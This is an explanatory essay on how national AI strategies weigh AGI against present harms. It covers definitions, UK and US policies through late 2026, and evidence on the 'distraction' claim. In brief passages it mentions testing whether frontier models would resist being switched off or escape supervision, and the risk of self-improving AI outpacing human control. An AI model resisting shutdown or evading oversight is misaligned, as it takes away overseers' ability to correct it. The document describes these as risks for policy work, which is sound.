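# Near-term AI policy and policy for artificial general intelligence in national strategies

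## What is the disagreement about?

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for artificial intelligence that sets out its goals, its spending, its rules and the bodies that will carry them out. The people who write and criticise these plans disagree about how much attention the plans should give to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Some want the state to prepare for AGI, or to help build it. Others think this takes time and money away from work on the AI that already exists, which screens job applicants, helps fraudsters write convincing messages, and has yet to reach many of the firms that could use it.

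A ministry with money for twenty new posts could hire inspectors to enforce the law on automated hiring, where software ranks or rejects applicants before anyone reads what they wrote. California's regulators were already tightening their scrutiny of such tools in July 2026, amid reports of racial bias, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). Or the ministry could hire people to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to find out whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, and whether it would resist being switched off.

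An official who expects AGI within five years will probably favour the testers, and one who expects it in fifty years will probably favour the inspectors. But two officials who agree on the date could still disagree, because one of them doubts that twenty testers in a mid-sized country would change what any AI company does, or thinks that the rejected applicants have the stronger claim whatever happens later.

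### Terms and instruments

The definition of AGI above is close to the one that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They describe a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, but don't specify which people. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) chose the well-educated adult as the standard and built a test around it. The test gives equal weight to ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, including reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and the storage of long-term memories. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores are now out of date, but the test's design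 still matters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that this standard requires parity across the whole range of abilities, so a system that is too weak in some of them fails, however strong it is in others.

Other definitions would lead to different conclusions. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system that can do more or less any cognitive task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as walking. It also rejects the well-educated adult as a benchmark because human cognition is not general. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* uses this example to show how loose the term has become. Some critics conclude that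 it is too loose to plan around.

The choice has practical consequences for a ministry. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion, the spread of a technology's use through an economy. A labour ministry could therefore face mass redundancies from AI that fails their test, or very few from AI that passes it.

Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects this definition and many others. The US government recently gave the term an official meaning that has little to do with Bostrom's. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order applies the new name to whatever US law already defines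 as AI, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, and it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. A week earlier, Croxton (2026) had pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase was already a term of art. A US budget line for "super intelligence" may now pay for a chatbot at a tax office. Such confusion can do damage because, as *Concepts in advanced AI governance* argues, the terms lawmakers adopt affect policy agendas and how well courts and agencies can enforce a law.

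Governments carry out their strategies by paying for research, building or renting computing power, deciding what software public bodies buy, writing rules, setting up testing bodies, training workers and officials, and negotiating with other governments. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) define AI policy about as broadly, including codes of conduct, standards, economic policy and legislation.

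Governments can use the same policy instrument for different purposes, so a list of instruments does not show what a government is trying to do. A public supercomputer, for example, can train a rival to the leading models or run drug studies for a university hospital. A policy is AGI-oriented if it would lose its justification were AGI impossible within the planning period. Applied AI policy concerns AI that exists or is about to enter use, and its justification does not depend on whether AGI ever arrives.

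### Four aims

Two of the aims in this dispute concern AGI and two concern today's AI, and people who share one aim often reject the other aim in the same pair.

The most ambitious goal is to build AGI first. The US government's website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and security benefits. This wording covers AI in general. The argument becomes one about AGI when the reason given for hurrying is that the first country to build AGI would gain a lead that no one else could close.

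Policies to guard against AGI aim to detect dangerous systems, contain them, or forbid anyone to build them. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a September 2026 proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Milder policies fund government testers or require companies to report incidents.

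Canada's strategy of June 2026 aims to spread the use of today's AI. Xinhua's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026) reports targets of raising AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034 and creating 250,000 new AI-related jobs within five years. The measures include basic AI training for all Canadians, help for small and medium-sized businesses, and a public supercomputer. A government could want all of this even if AI stopped improving.

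Limiting present harms means reducing the damage AI already does through biased decisions, fraud, privacy breaches and lost jobs. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI* (2026) contains proposals on fairness in health care, government benefits, education and worker protection. The ministry's hiring inspectors also fall into this category.

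Separating the two aims explains some odd alliances. Sanders and Casar oppose the race to build superintelligence because they take the prospect seriously, so they reject one AGI aim and support the other. The Trump administration does nearly the opposite. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, on the day of the renaming order, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy will reject the case for both aims, yet the same newspaper article can present all three positions as scepticism about "AGI policy". A complaint that a strategy pays too much attention to AGI is hard to assess until the critic says which kind of attention they mean.

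The two aims of applied policy, increasing AI adoption and regulating AI use, can also conflict. Each firm that buys software to sort job applications raises the country's adoption rate but also gives inspectors more to check. A government can therefore promise to put applied policy ahead of AGI without saying whether it wants more or less of this software.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

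Much of the literature sorts the participants by time instead of by aim. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists", and proposed to regroup them by why they want AI at all. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went after the labels themselves. In their analysis "near-term" and "long-term" bundle together four separate differences:

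- **Capabilities:** whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to look at immediate effects on society or at effects much further into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to work on problems that people understand fairly well or on speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether to consider effects of every size or to give priority to the very large ones.

Each of these is a spectrum, and a problem can fall at the near end of one and the far end of another. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of injustice from algorithms already in use, which could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. This is a long-term impact from a capability that already exists. Suppose a hiring tool rejects qualified applicants from one part of a city. They miss their first jobs, and with them the experience that later employers ask for. If a developer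 then trains the next tool on records of successful employees, few people from that part of the city will be in the records, and the bias will continue after the first tool is replaced.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that existing AI capabilities can raise the chance of a catastrophe for all humanity, even without AGI, by making other dangers worse. For example, rivalry over AI could make war between great powers more likely, which could push them towards using weapons of mass destruction. The paper identifies plausible causes but doesn't estimate how strong they are. Its argument is still enough to show that extreme risks shouldn't be treated as a concern only for the distant future.

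The ministry's choice does not fit the labels either. Testers of frontier models examine existing systems, and some of the harms they look for have already happened. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks, and that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An official who thinks AGI is fifty years away could hire the testers for those reasons alone.

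Confusion about time has also led people to misunderstand each other's arguments. Prunkl and Whittlestone recount how the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the dispute as a disagreement about how important and tractable it was to work on the risk now, which a survey about dates could not settle.

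Some writers keep the labels and define them precisely. Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or that developers are actively building with a clear path to deployment, and long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. The first definition is based on feasibility and the second on capability, so neither specifies a date. Baum points out that near-term AI could therefore stay in use for decades, and that long-term AI could arrive quite soon. For example, the US Air Force plans to fly its B-52H bombers, built in the 1960s, through the 2050s, and it could fit them with current targeting software and never replace it. The categories can also overlap, since an AGI that a company had a clear path to building would belong to both.

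### What AI can do in late 2026

AGI seemed remote in 2016, and a reader who still thinks of it that way will misjudge the dispute. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December, agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Leading systems had also reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions by February. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and more than a billion people use it. Progress has been uneven. Bengio and colleagues noted in February that systems that could answer expert-level science questions still struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. Whether AGI is close, or already here, depends partly on the definition, and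 forecasts differ widely.

### Three questions for a government

One disagreement is whether attention to AGI takes anything away from present problems. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered only risks at the frontier and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had included. Bengio and colleagues present this as a division of labour with a United Nations panel that looks at AI more broadly. A critic could call the narrower scope a diversion, but proving it would require evidence that staff or money moved as well.

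People also disagree about how much forecasts of AGI's arrival should affect a national plan, since the forecasts differ by decades. Inspectors and testers both take time to recruit and train, so a ministry has to decide whether to hire them before it knows whether it will need them.

Both camps say they are being cautious, and the hardest question may be what caution requires. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which a government that acts too early can entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. This leaves open which mistake would be harder to undo.

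## What have American and British strategies said about AGI since 2016?

Over the past decade, American and British leaders have spoken strongly about very advanced AI but made few commitments. When they did set deadlines or spend money, they usually had a narrower reason, such as the risk that a new model would help someone break into a hospital's computers.

A strategy can include a statement that commits the government to nothing, so it helps to check whether each statement came with money, an office, a legal duty or a deadline. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, explain why these can't substitute for one another. A legislature can pass a law whose duties have no effect until someone writes the detailed rules. A government can fund a strategy without giving anyone a right to enforce it. Voluntary guidance can be far more detailed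 than a law but carry no penalty for companies that ignore it.

### Britain, 2021 to 2025

In 2016 the Obama White House advised that distant worries about general AI should have little effect on current policy. Boris Johnson's government went a little further in the UK's *National AI Strategy* (2021), a ten-year plan that discusses AGI in two places. The first, a passage on the longer term, notes how often promises about AI have slipped since the 1950s, concedes that AGI may sound like science fiction, and puts the effects of existing systems first. But it also adopts a "firm stance" that the government should take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer the technology in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction". Some forty pages later, the strategy says the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals differ from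 what people want. It then moves on to deepfakes, disinformation and attacks on infrastructure in the next paragraph.

The chapter on governance closes with ten actions, the last two of which bear on AGI. Under the ninth, the Office for AI, the team then in charge of AI policy, was to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks across government, including a check of the government's technical expertise. Under the tenth, officials were to work with defence and security bodies and leading researchers to understand how to prevent catastrophes. A summary near the front adds a six-month deadline for setting up "horizon scanning" for AI safety.

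These actions only involve gathering information. They require nothing of companies, and the strategy gives no budget for either, though it lists £250 million for an AI laboratory in the National Health Service and another £250 million for connected and self-driving vehicles. The deadline is also somewhat doubtful, though not because the subject was AGI. The same ministers promised a White Paper on ordinary AI regulation for early 2022, and it did not appear until March 2023.

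By then ChatGPT had changed the politics. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted a summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park.

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration there with the European Union. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and of difficulty keeping them under human control, but it imposed no legal duties. Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body whose researchers test frontier models. Unlike the 2021 strategy, this gave Britain an office with staff and a budget. But the institute could not require companies to hand over their models, so it could test only those they agreed to share. Prabhakar and colleagues note that companies made voluntary commitments in a follow-up process in Seoul, and that Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration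 at the 2025 summit in Paris.

The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which the technology investor Matt Clifford drew up for Keir Starmer's government, gave priority to building up Britain's AI industry. Almost all of its main proposals would make sense even if AGI were impossible. The fifty recommendations included a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030, "AI growth zones" where developers could build data centres more quickly, and a unit to back British AI companies. Clifford expected AI to keep improving fast and wanted Britain to own part of the industry. He also advised ministers to keep supporting the safety institute.

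In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised to place a legal duty on the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but Britain still had no such law in December 2026.

### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, gives his reasons. He thinks AI may be close to improving itself with little or no human involvement (recursive self-improvement), in ways that nobody fully understands or could be sure of controlling. Burnham had heard this warning from the heads of AI companies and from the AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. He asked the institute to publish its letter to him. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace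 human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have good reason to trust that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and is kept from people who would misuse it.

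Most of these measures would be worth having without AGI. Incident reports, outside checks and the ability to step in are useful even for a system that wrongly stops somebody's benefits. The urgency depends on the prospect of far more capable AI, because a system that officials can't correct after the fact has to be safe beforehand.

Burnham backed his words with more concrete steps than Johnson's ministers had. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI and will chair it himself. He also promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The summit meant to agree the compact takes place in Manchester in November 2027. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) suspects, based on Burnham's first months in office, that this timetable could shift a good deal.

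The latest British Budget added £500 million to an earlier £200 million, but the new money covers the testing of frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. That includes both protecting councils against ransomware and testing whether a model can escape supervision. Without a breakdown, nobody can call the £500 million preparation for AGI or a diversion of money towards it.

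The new legal duties concern cyberattacks. A few days before Burnham spoke, attackers struck the Department for Work and Pensions, probably with the help of AI tools. His government plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and raise the fines for those that cut corners. Burnham used the phrase "tipping point" for both worries. In the official announcement it refers to AI that improves itself, while Barker quotes him using it after the attack for a technology that could start to do "significant harm".

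Developers of frontier models face no comparable duty yet. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated British AI bill in September 2026, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles first. That order is defensible because most frontier developers are American, and a British law would reach them mainly through their business in Britain. But if the summit fails, Britain could have neither a compact nor a law.

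### The United States, 2023 to 2025

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was the strictest federal rule on frontier developers in this period. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, and to share the results of their safety tests. Companies could check computing power in their own records, so nobody had to decide whether a model counted as AGI. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the order also covered civil rights and the government's own use and purchase of AI. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

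The clearest call to build AGI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China. In November 2024 it asked Congress to fund a race to AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The commissioners wanted multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and they wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies the top priority rating so that suppliers would fill those orders first. They described AGI as matching people in every cognitive domain and surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. The commission can only advise, so its proposal did not provide funding or require anyone to act.

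A year later, Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project, likening its urgency and ambition to those of the Genesis Mission in the order that launched it (Federal Register, 2025). The mission aims to speed up science, a goal that doesn't depend on anyone reaching AGI. The government will train models on its large scientific datasets and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the energy secretary will lead the mission, which will draw on the national laboratories and their supercomputers.

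Trump's main strategy, the AI Action Plan of July 2025, does not use the term AGI. Prabhakar and colleagues count more than 90 actions in it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security lists the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, American AI infrastructure, and leadership in AI diplomacy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on advanced AI stresses removing rules that hold the industry back, and lists a December 2025 order meant to protect companies from a patchwork of state laws. The order matters because, as Prabhakar and colleagues point out, the country has no comprehensive federal AI statute and the states supply many of its binding rules.

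The plan could speed up the pursuit of AGI without using the term. A company that gets its data centre built a year sooner can use it to train a more general model, whatever the government wrote in the strategy. Conversely, the commission could call for AGI without having any effect.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Neither AGI nor superintelligence appears in the order, which is mostly about hacking. Trump gave departments 30 days to prioritise defending military and civilian networks, and to form a clearinghouse in which officials, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. He also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

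Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of a model's cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic espionage and the security of secret networks, decides which models meet that threshold.

Officials also had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. A participating company can ask whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The company and officials can choose those partners together. A bank or water company with early access could use the model to find and repair its weak points before attackers had a model as capable. The order sets no waiting period before public release.

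This part of Trump's order states that it does not authorise any requirement for a licence or official permission to develop or release a model. All the duties fall on officials. The order provides no new money, makes the work subject to available funds, and tells the budget office to look for existing grant programmes with money to spare. This is applied policy under the definition in the previous section, because a model that finds software flaws faster than people can repair them is a problem even if AI never becomes general.

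Outsiders have found it hard to judge how the arrangement works. In September 2026 a group of organisations asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules for frontier AI.

In June Trump also issued a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's summary, it holds commanders, directors and agency heads accountable for meeting its obligations, under a chain of command up to the president. The memorandum binds the officials it covers to a modest version of Burnham's principle that people should stay in control.

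### The Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump's language changed in the autumn. On 29 September 2026, he and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on how companies control their frontier models. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories, and reports that Anthropic and Nvidia also attended the White House meeting.

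Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers of safeguards in the accord: controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. If a company discovered that its new model could write working malware, its engineers could limit what the model will do or who may use it. Another team inside the company would watch whether the limits hold. Outside auditors would check the work of both teams, and the board would see the results and could delay the release. Banks manage their own risks in a similar way, but a bank also answers to a regulator who can fine it or shut it down.

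Nobody has that role in the accord. It is "morally binding", a phrase quoted by Free Press Journal, so a company that broke its promise would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no legal penalty. Much then depends on who picks the auditors and what happens after a bad audit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That may be too harsh. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding, and a law would be easier to write around audits that companies already carry out than from scratch.

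On the same day, Trump signed the renaming order described earlier, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). The order is separate from the accord, as Compton (2026) makes clear in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Trump's stated reason for the new name is that today's frontier systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. But the order borrows a legal definition that covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set.

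Agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but they have done so inconsistently. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that describes an initiative on AI supply chains as the department's main effort on "Super Intelligence" but then reverts to "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, predicted that from 2027 Congress would use the new term only for a frontier model at or near real superintelligence. Trump has called people who keep using the old term "the enemy", but he said in December that the technology might sometimes be "too super".

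The science adviser's deadline for a new definition passed on 28 November, but on 6 December Giella was still quoting the definition from the original order.

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's efforts so that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes a team of four under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The team is to coordinate among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. Giella credits Clayton's team with new guidance on how companies should comply with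 the law when they use AI, but the Justice Department published that guidance in the name of its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which may be a different body.

### Do the words predict money or duties?

On this evidence, official bodies that name AGI don't do more about it than those that use other terms, and they may do less. Johnson's ministers named AGI and ordered some studies. The US-China commission wanted a crash programme to build it but could only recommend one. Sunak's summit used the term "frontier AI" and led to a testing institute, and Biden required developers to report to the government on the basis of computing power. Trump's renaming order requires almost nothing beyond the use of the new terms.

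When a government moves from warnings to rules, it tends to replace AGI with a quantity of computing or a particular dangerous ability. One explanation is that officials need something they can check. The National Security Agency can give a model a set of networks to attack and count how many it gets into. Officials could not test for "general intelligence" this way without first settling its definition, and a company that disliked the result would have good grounds to challenge it.

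Politics may be another reason strategies leave out the term AGI. Ministers who felt they had to mention science fiction in 2021 knew how AGI sounded to voters and colleagues. Someone worried about AGI can get a testing institute funded more easily by talking about frontier models and hackers, so that worry may still be behind a document that never uses the term. Governments also use ambitious terms for narrower work. The US Department of Energy recently announced Genesis Mission awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but Giella notes that the projects include one on chemical separations and another on modelling what lies underground.

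This makes word counts a poor guide. A count of "super intelligence" in American government documents would show a large increase in late 2026, mostly because of an order about vocabulary. A better test would compare what many governments wrote about AGI with what they later spent and enacted.

Prabhakar and colleagues compare eight jurisdictions, including Britain, the United States, China and the European Union. They gather each one's laws, strategies, funding programmes and guidance into a single dated collection, then score it on whether it governs serious risks, whether the responsible bodies can carry it out, how much of an AI system's life it covers, and how it protects the people affected. They assess public benefit and responsible innovation separately. They must tie every score to a particular provision, so a warning about AGI receives no credit on its own.

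Prabhakar and colleagues find that the collections differ in legal force, in the institutions behind them, and in the weight they give to development versus protection, and that countries don't divide neatly into two camps. Britain, for example, relies on the regulators of each sector, while the EU has one law that ranks uses of AI by risk. The scores cover only written policy, not enforcement or results. Prabhakar and colleagues also chose the eight for their variety, so the findings can't be generalized to all governments. They stopped collecting on 15 August 2026, before the accord, the renaming order and Burnham's announcement.

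It is hard to say how much the 2021 strategy's sentence on AGI contributed to later commitments. A defender of the strategy could argue that it made AGI a respectable subject for civil servants to study, and that Britain had an institute two years later. The order of events fits, but ChatGPT came out in between and alarmed governments that had never written about AGI. AI also improved enormously between 2021 and 2026, which would have increased commitments whether or not politicians used the term. We can't separate these causes using a dozen documents from two countries under six leaders.

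| Date | Document or event | What it said about AGI or similar AI | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2021 | UK National AI Strategy | Takes the risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously | Studies and monitoring; six months to set up horizon scanning |
| Oct 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Threshold based on computing power | Reporting duty for developers, until January 2025 |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley summit | Catastrophic harm from frontier models | A testing institute without legal powers |
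| Nov 2024 | US-China commission | Race to build AGI | Nothing; advice to Congress |
| Jan 2025 | UK AI Opportunities Action Plan | Expects rapid progress in AI | Target for public computing power by 2030 |
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | Does not use the term | More than 90 actions, on other grounds |
| Nov 2025 | US Genesis Mission | Manhattan Project comparison, for science | Energy secretary in charge; national laboratories |
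| June 2026 | US Executive Order 14409 | Does not use the term; cyber abilities | Deadlines for agencies; voluntary for companies |
| Sept 2026 | US Accord on Super Intelligence | "Super Intelligence" as a name for frontier AI | Four layers of control, all voluntary |
| Sept 2026 | US renaming order | "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI | Duty on agencies to use the term; 60 days to draft a definition |
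| Oct 2026 | US Super Intelligence Force | Lead the world in "Super Intelligence" | A team of four |
| Nov 2026 | Burnham's call for human control | AI that improves itself beyond human control | Cabinet committee; part of £500 million; no law for developers yet |

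## Does attention to AGI take attention and money from present problems?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to AGI or extinction risk reduces the attention or resources given to harms AI already causes. If it is true, a government's warning about AGI could do harm even if the government commits to nothing. Critics made this argument most forcefully in mid-2023, after leading scientists and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

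In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise its two complaints in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk. Price and Connelly (2023) replied to the editorial within weeks in *Nature and the Machines*.

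Other critics made the same argument. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, said that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needed to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, complained that a science-fiction story was distracting people from problems they could start on immediately. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed some of those problems, including wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. Janet Haven, who runs the research institute Data & Society, told US senators that hypothetical risks should not distract Congress from passing laws against harms that Americans suffer today.

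Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, made the most testable version of the claim. She said that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Spending and legislative time can be checked in records, whereas it is harder to measure whether a conversation has been hijacked. AGI could also dominate the conversation without taking money from present problems.

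### How the diversion is supposed to happen

Most critics asserted the effect without explaining it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explained it in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in July 2023. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can think about only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so they focus on the same things, even if nobody behaves badly. For example, a famous scientist warns of extinction, reporters cover the warning, an opposition member asks the minister about it, and civil servants spend a week on the answer. Researchers notice what ministers are asking about and write their next grant applications to match.

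Richards and colleagues add that giving priority to extinction risk may weaken work on known harms, while work on known harms doesn't weaken protection against extinction. Teaching people to resist manipulation by today's chatbots, for example, would also help against a cleverer system later. They worry about badly aimed rules as well as lost time. If lawmakers restrict the open release of AI models to stop a future system from escaping control, they may also make it harder for outsiders to inspect models and for small companies to compete. Richards and colleagues object to making extinction risk a global priority, but they don't want research on it to stop.

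The claim that work on AGI takes resources from present problems, but not the reverse, is hard to accept for an organisation with fixed staff. If a ministry has twenty people testing frontier models and they spend half their time auditing hiring software, they will run fewer tests of whether those models can help users work with dangerous pathogens.

The fact that attention is finite doesn't prove the hypothesis either, because time spent on AGI can come from topics other than AI. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 100 hours a year on AI, all of them on present harms. Then the risk of extinction from AI makes the news, and the committee spends 30 hours on it. If the total for AI stays at 100 hours, present harms lose 30. But if the news makes members more worried about AI in general, they may take 50 hours from broadband policy and spend 150 on AI. Present harms then get 120 hours,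 20 more than before.

The hypothesis is therefore true only if attention to AGI takes attention from present harms rather than from some other subject, and if this loss is larger than any gain from people who hear about one risk of AI and start to worry about the others. The lost attention must also have been useful. If a committee would otherwise have spent its time on a bill it did not intend to pass, nobody has lost any protection.

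Swoboda and colleagues broke the argument into premises and found most of them unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction grew, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both more simply. They concede there may be some trade-offs, for instance between removing bias from training data and working on more extreme risks. They are not neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 call to pause the training of the largest models.

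One of their examples is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024 vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models and signed several on deepfakes. This is the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis would predict. In autumn 2025 he signed a law on frontier models and, two weeks later, vetoed a bill on automated decisions about workers, which looks like the predicted pattern. But he objected to that bill because its notice rules would have covered even harmless software, and in the same weeks he signed a law on companion chatbots. Counting laws without considering his reasons could therefore support either side, depending on the year.

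### Three experiments on public opinion

In the best-known direct test, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All were recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and nobody could take part twice. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data, which made it harder to present a chance result as one they had predicted.

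One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that described AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in tone or politics from affecting the answers.

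Participants then rated the risks. In the February study, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how many points the extinction headlines moved the ratings on each scale.

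| What participants rated | Feb 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because anyone who tests dozens of hypotheses will get a few striking results by chance.

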